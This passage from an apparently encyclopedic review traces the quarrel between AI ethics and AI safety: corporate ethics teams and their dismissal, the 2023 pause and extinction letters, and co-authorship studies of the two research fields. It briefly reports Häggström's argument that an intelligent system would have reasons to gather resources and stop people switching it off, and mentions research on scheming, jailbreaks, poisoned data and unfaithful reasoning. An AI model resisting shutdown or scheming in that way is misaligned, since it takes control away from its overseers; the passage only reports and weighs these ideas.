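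The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the same charge from inside the European expert group. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations and only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed banning autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members got the term "red lines" removed, and the final text referred to "tensions" that developers should weigh. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world, but in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* he called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy.

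The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as very intelligent systems becoming independent of people. Klöver and Fanta report that two prominent academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. People with different concerns had joined the group under a broad label, but the ethicists were still unwilling to sign a warning about superintelligence. People on both sides could nevertheless share a distrust of corporate ethics. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, endorsed Metzinger's complaint about industry.

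Rodrigo Ochigame, who had been a graduate student in the AI ethics group of MIT Media Lab director Joichi Ito, went further in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The article distinguishes three possibilities for a technology: no legal regulation, mild regulation that requires technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies like the first two and oppose the third, and Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" served this preference. While several cities were banning their own use of facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for laws that would require tests for bias.

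Ochigame's best evidence comes from the Partnership on AI, whose staff drafted a statement in 2018 on California's plan for risk scores in bail decisions. Ochigame and three colleagues, whose research had led them to oppose such scores, objected that the draft treated the problem as one that better data could solve. Ito privately agreed that the Partnership would "water down" such criticism, but the lab remained a member. The final statement did note that many experts opposed detaining people based on a score alone.

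The broader claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the whole field is weaker. The workshops began two years before the Partnership, and Google and Facebook helped fund the meeting where *Gender Shades* embarrassed two of the Partnership's founders.

Defenders of ethics had two replies. In a paper for the 2020 FAT* conference, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", or dismissing moral argument altogether because companies misuse it. The second, more practical reply is that employees who want to stop a harmful product have little chance if doing so would hurt sales, but a better one if their company has publicly promised to be fair. A label that companies accept gives these employees jobs, budgets and wording they can quote to their managers.

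### What happened to the corporate teams

For a while, insiders got results. In 2021 Twitter's ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, published a study showing that the company's photo-cropping program favoured women over men and white faces over Black ones. Twitter largely stopped using it. In 2022 Microsoft adopted a stricter internal standard for responsible AI and began to withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender from their faces, which *Gender Shades* had tested five years earlier.

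The dispute at Google concerned a more important product, large language models. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", or take the Google employees' names off it. The paper criticised the models' energy use and the prejudices in their training data. Gebru set conditions for complying and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

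Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. FAccT published the paper that March, and its organisers suspended Google's sponsorship for the year, which is evidence against the idea that sponsors controlled the field. Two months later, Google said it would double its AI ethics staff to 200, even though it appeared to be giving them less freedom.

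The cuts began in September 2022, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, broke up its responsible innovation team. After Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, the company dismissed almost all of its ethics team. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, and in March 2023 the company laid off the last seven. According to the newsletter Platformer, an executive had told the team that senior managers were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. In November 2023, Meta split up its responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

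These cuts are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they look, because technology companies were laying off tens of thousands of people in all kinds of jobs, and Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff. Microsoft also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and said in May 2023 that almost 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Teams that used the rival vocabulary were no better protected. OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured.

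Since then, responsible-AI work has mostly moved closer to the people who build the models. Google transferred its responsible-AI research teams to DeepMind in 2024 for this purpose. Staff there may be able to fix problems earlier, but they report to the managers whose products they are supposed to question. Companies don't publish comparable staffing figures, so it is impossible to say whether more or fewer people do this work in 2026 than in 2021. The term "responsible AI" is still in use, and the Partnership on AI, now ten years old, still maintains that AI can be built responsibly.

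The promises have been less durable. In February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. That July, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required the language models that agencies buy to be free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies that wanted federal contracts now had a reason to talk less about fairness between groups. The researchers had few allies on the right. Of the 54 people who described their political views in the FAccT survey, none chose conservative or libertarian.

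European law has been a more reliable support. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Its bans, which took effect in February 2025, cover social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Three of Metzinger's four red lines thus came back at least partly as law, though military uses are exempt. The ethics guidelines slowed work on regulation at first, because the expert group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 to finish them. But they did not prevent regulation in Europe, and lawmakers drew on them when writing the Act.

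The reply to the charge of ethics washing is therefore only partly right. Insiders could fix a photo cropper or retire a minor feature, but they had much less influence when they questioned a product central to the company's plans. Voluntary promises lasted only as long as the company wanted to keep them.

### Justice, accountability and power

By 2020, some researchers and campaigners had given up on the term "ethics". The philosopher Jaana Parviainen explains in DIGIt0's *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics* that academics and companies had come to use the same terms, which made research harder to distinguish from corporate rhetoric. When the digital-rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it warned in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethics was not enough without binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020. It had not seen the Partnership change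 how member companies behaved, and it wanted human-rights assessments and outright bans "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach".

"Accountability" is the mildest of the alternatives. In ordinary speech, it means that somebody can demand an explanation and impose a penalty, so using the word implies a role for regulators, courts or at least independent auditors. But it can also take on a narrower meaning. In *Gender Shades* it meant reporting a program's accuracy for each group and working to close the gaps, which a company can do without answering to anyone.

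"Justice" implies that somebody has suffered a wrong and deserves a remedy. The word also lets people say that a system should not exist. Buolamwini chose it in 2016 for her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein listed "ethics", "fairness" and even "accountability" among concepts that leave existing power structures in place, and proposed "justice", "equity" and others instead. As with "environmental justice", the link to civil rights probably makes the work easier to attack as a diversity programme.

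The label "power" commits its users to more than the other labels do. In July 2020 the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri urged readers of *Nature* to ask how AI shifts power, rather than whether it is good or fair. Even an accurate and unbiased program for monitoring warehouse workers would fail that test if it left them with less control over their jobs. The remedies include unions, competition law and public ownership, which are hard for a company to endorse and for many conservatives to accept. The ACM FAccT conference now asks for research on the "distribution of power", but only as one of several subjects.

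Sales departments are less likely to use these words, but people who use them are also less likely to work inside the companies they criticise. In December 2021, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations. She could publish what she liked about Google's models but no longer had any say in how Google built them.

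## The 2023 open letters and the quarrel between safety and ethics

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Over the next 11 weeks, people who feared advanced AI published two open letters, and researchers in AI ethics criticized both. The mild wording of 2015 had postponed this argument, which now took place in public.

### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue and that people could keep using products already on the market. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the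 letter.

The institute had tried to appeal to both sides. The signatories asked whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and also about propaganda and job losses. They wanted AI to become more "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", a list that draws on nearly every vocabulary in the field. They called for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm and watermarks to identify synthetic media. Their first footnote cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Timnit Gebru left Google.

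Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and the linguist Emily Bender, the paper's four listed authors, replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms they said were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. The summary from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and that regulators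 should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

They also distrusted the organisers. In a passage reproduced in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), they wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization" but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. The institute had to start verifying signatures after pranksters added the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, though LeCun had signed the 2015 letter.

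Other researchers soon backed the reply. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), the research group Data & Society called for regulation based on people's rights and said the industry should not set the values for these systems.

The pause letter shows that shared vocabulary is not always enough to unite a coalition. The institute had borrowed the ethicists' vocabulary, cited their research and recommended some of their policies, but the people it cited still refused to join. They objected to its picture of AI as a powerful mind and to the people presenting that picture, and better wording would not have changed either.

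### The statement on extinction

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single 22-word sentence holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared those concerns.

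More than 350 people signed at first, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the letter asking them to pause. In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem but names no cause or culprit, and its only remedy is to give the problem priority. An executive could therefore sign it and still approve a larger training run.

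The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the signatories as a "historic coalition" that included ethicists, legal scholars and physicists. They did include people from camps that are usually separate, such as Marian Croak, who ran Google's center for responsible AI, and Bill McKibben, a well-known climate campaigner. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also signed, although she and Gyevnar later argued that tying AI safety to existential risk drives people away. But the signatories had agreed only to a one-sentence statement, not to act together as a coalition would.

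Bender called the statement a distraction the same day, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, developed the argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They cited as real harms wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that managers use to underpay workers.

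### Was it a schism?

That July, Bender published an essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". The history of the two fields mostly supports her objection to the word, which implies that they were once united. They began more than a decade apart, with different people working on different problems. The two groups met in places such as the Partnership on AI, but they had never been one movement, so anyone who wants them to cooperate is proposing a new alliance.

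Bender also did not accept that the sides had equally good cases. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) cites her essay for the view that AI is unlikely to hurt elites before it has hurt everybody else, and the claim that the safety side's concerns are rooted in eugenics.

"The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, sets out that claim at length. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap, and several of them look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman AI or the settlement of space. The paper argues that these movements supplied the main motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and that their ideals descend from twentieth-century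 Anglo-American eugenics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI. They say these developers' systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety protocols for those. They therefore do not object to the word "safety" in its ordinary engineering sense.

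Häggström (2024), who says his heart is mostly with the safety side, replied from that side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Torres holds that safety researchers who now want to slow AI down will join the race once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström once found this absurd but came to see some basis for it, because the heads of the leading companies had signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and because many safety researchers had until recently avoided talk of slowing down for fear of looking like Luddites.

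He nevertheless accuses Gebru and Torres of trying to escalate the conflict by misleading means. Hinton had said that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but had added that these were already happening and that people must confront them urgently. Gebru and Torres quoted him without the addition, which made him sound indifferent to present harms.

The history is right about some of the founders, such as Yudkowsky, whose early readers were transhumanists. But Bristow and colleagues note that even the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs, and explaining where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true. The same objection applies to Häggström's suggestion, which he admits is speculative, that ethicists dismiss extinction because they are used to joking about science fiction, or because their politics makes it hard to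 think about a danger that kills rich and poor alike. Neither explanation helps a reader judge how dangerous AI is.

### Which harms are real

Neither the signatories of the pause letter nor Hinton denied that AI causes harm today. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest disagreement is over how likely people are to lose control of AI. One side expects that developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, and the other thinks this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future.

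Häggström argues that machines can probably surpass human intelligence, because evolution produced it by a crude process that is unlikely to have found the best possible design. He thinks recent progress suggests this may happen soon. A very intelligent system can have almost any goal, and nearly any goal gives it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. He therefore takes seriously the danger that such a system may come into conflict with us unless its designers make it care about human welfare.

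Hanna and Bender reject an early step in this argument. They wrote that language models produce fluent text without understanding or reasoning, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. Models have since become far more capable than that comparison suggests. This strengthens Häggström's claim about what machines can do, but it doesn't show that a capable machine would have dangerous goals or that people would fail to control it.

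The two sides could keep arguing even if they agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe is. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. That figure will alarm someone who wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, but someone who gives priority to those who are worst off now may still want to help a man police arrested because of a faulty face match. A new label would not remove the disagreement about probability or the one about values.

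### Who causes the harm and who should be heard

The quarrel over blame is partly about wording. The extinction statement refers to a risk "from AI" without mentioning people, while the Stochastic Parrots statement on the pause letter blamed harm on the people and companies that build and deploy AI. But the pause letter had also criticized companies for an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Both sides could accept a statement that companies are building systems they don't control.

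Ethicists and safety researchers still disagree about how free those companies are. According to Bristow and colleagues, the typical ethicist thinks developers have a lot of control over what their technology does and should answer for it, while the typical safety researcher thinks competition between firms and countries leaves each developer with less choice. People who hold the second view may work with a company, or inside one, hoping to make the race safer, but to someone who blames the company, that looks like helping the culprit.

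The argument over who should advise governments also affects jobs, grants and access. Hanna and Bender told policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed work, including social science, and to distrust reports from company laboratories and from academic groups that depend on industry money. Other critics say that safety researchers come mostly from elite universities and are largely well-educated white men, so they may overlook what happens to everyone else. But many ethicists also work at universities in rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South.

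### Which remedies follow

The pause letter's signatories and its critics agreed most on policy. Both wanted watermarks and outside scrutiny of companies. An article in TIME argued for independent audits, which had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system escaping human control. Auditors can check for both kinds of danger without deciding which is worse. The article also recommended safety standards and human oversight of critical decisions.

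Some people acted on this agreement within months. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address "present harms and emerging threats". Gebru, researchers from Google DeepMind and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, all signed a statement against AI harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* also quotes Nelson saying that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". But Nelson was giving the view of a separate working group on AI policy, so signing the statement did not commit Gebru to that view.

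The two sides conflict on other policies. Licensing only a few developers of powerful AI would make them easier for officials to monitor, but it would give the large companies even more power. Openly published models spread that power but are hard to recall. Gebru and Torres oppose building AGI at all, while many safety researchers want to build it once they know how to do so safely. People who disagree about these things can support the same audit law, but they can't agree on a complete programme.

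### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The most common complaint in 2023 was that warnings about extinction drew attention away from harm already happening. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about extinction divert attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. Companies also found the complaint useful. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems.

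Few people explained how the distraction was supposed to work, but Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. Häggström replied that total attention need not be fixed, because a frightening story about superintelligence might make a reader more interested in AI's effects generally, including biased hiring.

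*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, on whether such narratives distract the public. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that tone would not vary between the groups.

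Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
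|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons in the study. Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 supports the distraction claim, and it just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. That fall did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and asked each person about every outcome. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

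People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity, so some participants may not have taken the question literally.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least straight away. They can't show the effect of months of news coverage, and most participants had probably seen plenty of it by 2024. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, because they could give every one a ten. Most of the critics were worried about donors and legislators, who have to divide limited money and hearing time, but Hoes and Gilardi did not study them.

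Evidence from 2023 fills some of that gap. Häggström cites an early review of searches, funding and policy suggesting that AI ethics gained considerable attention and money after the two letters. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On 1 November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days earlier, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.

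ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation, because it raised interest in everything about AI. AI ethics might have gained even more attention without the talk of extinction, and its share of the total may have shrunk. The agenda of the British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' account better, since most of its sessions on risk dealt with subjects close to loss of control or catastrophe. On the whole, the critics' claim looks wrong about the public's attention and doubtful about funding, and nobody has properly tested whether it holds for legislators' time.

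Technology companies could benefit from talk of extinction even if it distracted nobody. According to Bristow and colleagues, such talk makes the companies' products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. They report that some ethicists would be more willing to cooperate if safety researchers admitted this. Admitting it would not require anyone to change their estimate of the danger.

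### Are there only two camps?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed identifying the camps by their vocabulary in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023). "Doomsayers" talk about safety, "reformers" about ethics or integrity, and "warriors" about national security and economic competition. Schneier and Sanders use this vocabulary to look for motives. When an executive warns that China will win the AI race, for example, they advise asking who would receive the military contracts.

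Their third group is useful because a debate between safety and ethics leaves out people who mainly want their country to win. But they openly agree with the reformers, and few people would call themselves doomsayers. Vocabulary also doesn't reliably show which group someone belongs to. The pause letter's signatories asked for "trustworthy" and "transparent" AI, and Gebru and Torres asked for safety protocols.

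Bristow and colleagues go further and call the division into two camps a false binary. They think the labels themselves mislead people:

- "Ethics" is a poor name for one side, because protecting future generations is an ethical question too, and longtermism is a position in moral philosophy.
- "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that biased policing is not a matter of safety for the people whom the police stop.
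- "Long-term" is probably inaccurate, because loss of control could do serious damage within a decade. It also flatters the people who use it, whereas "short-term" makes concern about discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for a long time.
- "Alignment" can be a euphemism. Someone who loses a job offer to a biased program has suffered more than a "misalignment".

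Häggström also wants to drop "long-term", since many experts now expect the critical developments within years. The case for abandoning a word is strong when people on different sides reject it. Dropping "long-term" would remove some needless insults, but it would not bring people's estimates of the danger closer together.

Bristow and colleagues also argue that individuals rarely match the stereotypes. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies have too much power and whether developers should publish their models, and a person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others. Some groups belong to neither camp, including open-source programmers, security professionals and "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster. Bristow and colleagues worry that people who keep hearing about two hostile camps will join one of them, and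 that political parties may then adopt one each.

They are convincing about individuals but less so about what the two sides share. Much of the common ground they describe, such as wanting responsible development and input from many disciplines, is as easy to accept as the AI principles of 2019, and most companies would accept it too. They also found the subject so sensitive that they withheld some references and thanked nobody by name. Even a false picture of the division can affect whom people are willing to be seen agreeing with, and co-authorship records are a better test of the division than essays about it.

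Häggström sees ethics and safety as natural allies against the accelerationists, who play down both sets of risks. Torres instead groups safety researchers with the accelerationists. A third grouping appeared in June 2023, when LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, on whether AI threatens human existence. Häggström counts LeCun as an accelerationist and Mitchell as an ethicist, and calls them an awkward team. Both thought extinction was not a serious prospect, but they might well have disagreed about whether governments should restrain AI companies.

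## How separate the safety and ethics research communities are

Studies of the co-authors and topics of published papers suggest that safety and ethics researchers mostly write with others in their own field, although the two fields increasingly study the same problems. These papers are a better guide to how thousands of researchers behave than the quarrel of 2023, which involved a few prominent people.

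### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" or "red teaming", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" or "facial recognition". In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, this filter caught most of the relevant papers but also let in many irrelevant ones, so they had a language model judge whether each remaining paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

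Keywords also determined how each paper was classified. A paper was "pure safety" if all its matching terms came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. Authors were labeled the same way, based on the terms in all their papers combined.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
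| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

An author with a single paper gets that paper's label, and only about 9% of these authors are mixed. Among authors with two or more papers, just over half have used both vocabularies, which suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other.

Roytburg and Miller linked any two of the 4,564 repeat authors who had written a paper together. They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that joined two authors of the same category. This share was 83.1%, and they concluded that more than four in five collaborations were between two people who worked only on safety or two who worked only on ethics.

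### What chance would produce

Even if everyone chose co-authors at random, some links would join authors in the same category. With the shares in the last row of the table, the chance that two random authors are both pure safety is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%. For pure ethics it is 5% and for mixed authors 26%, so about 38% of random links would join authors in the same category. Without the mixed authors, 55% are safety authors and 45% are ethics authors, and the share of same-category links rises to about 50%.

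The right baseline depends on how the paper handled mixed authors, which it doesn't explain. They can't have been left out, because homophily would then be 100% by definition. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, since it would have to contain only safety terms and only ethics terms.

Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, presumably the field whose terms the author used more. They report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety author go to another safety author, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. Together with the overall 83.1%, this means that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields, which leaves none for a third group.

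So the better comparison is 83.1% against about 50%, which is still a large difference. But half the authors in the network have used both vocabularies, and each of the 17 crossing links involves at least one of these authors.

The 50% baseline is rough because co-author links don't form at random. A paper with ten repeat authors creates 45 links at once, and most people write with colleagues and students from their own laboratory.

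The method itself also creates some of the similarity. Suppose two people write a paper together that is full of safety terms, and each writes a short ethics paper with somebody else. The joint paper pushes both towards the safety label, so they count as a matching pair partly because they wrote together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% was well above the figure for networks in which they had shuffled the labels. But shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison can't show how much of the excess comes from it. A fairer test would label each pair using only the papers they wrote separately.

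It is also unclear whether 83.1% is high for two neighbouring fields, because the study has no other pair to compare it with. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, cites Brazilian science, where about 65% of collaborations stayed within one discipline. That figure covers many disciplines instead of two, so the level expected by chance is different.

### The best-connected authors

According to the abstract of *Mind the Gap!*, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research, but the results in the paper are about authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety author to each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors were on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

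These figures are close to what the network produces with random labels, which is 86.4% for the top 5% and 52.9% for the top 1%. In most co-authorship networks, a few prolific people connect nearly everyone, so the concentration is only weak evidence of anything peculiar to safety and ethics.

Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing the top 400, about 9% of the network, raised it to 90.7%. Well-connected researchers evidently account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between the two communities, perhaps because senior academics supervise students with different interests. If a few of them retired or changed subject, the remaining authors would be more divided.

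The safety and ethics research communities would still be connected, though bradleclerc writes that connectivity falls to zero without the top 1% of authors. The zero in the study is the share of chains that ran through the top 1% after 100 authors were removed, and it is also zero when the labels are random. Chains between the fields remained after that removal, and 81.8% of them ran through the top 5%.

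AI safety also appears to be more tightly connected than AI ethics, which looks like a loose collection of small groups. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five links could connect. Such chains connected 23.6% of safety pairs, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. At that distance, an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics.

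### What counts as safety

The safety list included "AI robustness", "testing" and "validation", terms that many engineers use without having runaway machines in mind. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, classified many of the same papers using a narrower definition of safety. It covered work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Of the papers labelled ethics in the earlier study, 81.1% kept that label, but only 27.3% of those labelled safety kept theirs. Most of the other safety papers went to general machine learning or to a separate class for reliability and explanation.

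Much of the "safety community" in *Mind the Gap!* works on making image classifiers reliable or robots act cautiously. These researchers may seldom co-author papers with fairness researchers simply because they study different problems, and many probably had no view on the open letters.

The gap remains under the narrower definition. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 63 of the safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. However, about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the big machine-learning and language conferences where safety researchers publish, so the two groups often attend the same events.

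The safety and ethics papers used different words and different evidence. Only 8.8% of safety papers used any ethics vocabulary for harm. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Almost 10% of ethics papers drew on studies with participants and 5% on audits, compared with 1.1% and 0.4% of safety papers.

Some subjects that could belong to both fields end up in only one. Several papers found that filters and training meant to make language models less harmful treated speakers of African American English badly. Although this was a side effect of safety measures, the researchers presented it as an ethics problem. Of 254 papers that dealt seriously with race, only three described racial harm in safety terms, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

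Silva argues that the boundary between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who suffers. The counts are consistent with that but don't establish it. The study acknowledges that its definitions already classed most work on social bias as ethics, although it coded the vocabulary separately. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, so the catastrophes that supposedly define the field are also almost missing from its conference papers. This is probably because researchers publish much of that work elsewhere.

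### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research topics instead of researchers. They had previously argued that AI safety is much wider than existential risk. The first version of their new study, from March 2026, covered 3,550 papers, and the revised version covers 3,555. The ethics papers come from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. The safety papers come from an earlier collection of published research and from work, including preprints, by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

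One of the two then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Seven kinds of risk turned up often in both fields, though usually from different angles:

| Shared problem | Typical concern in ethics | Typical concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Explanations that affected people can use | Monitoring and controlling the model |
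| Wrong specifications | Misunderstandings between people and systems | Designers who misjudge what a system does |
| Poor benchmarks | Whether tests reveal unfair outcomes | Whether tests reveal dangerous or unreliable behaviour |
| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed training data | Consent, copyright and abusive material | What the model memorises and can do |
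| Changed conditions after training | Whether a system stays fair | Whether it keeps working |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, recently, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and poisoned training data |

Some risks belonged almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers paid much attention to software that manages workers, environmental inequality, or people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. Safety papers were almost alone in covering outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reach an answer. Ethics researchers often included affected people in their studies, but few safety researchers did.

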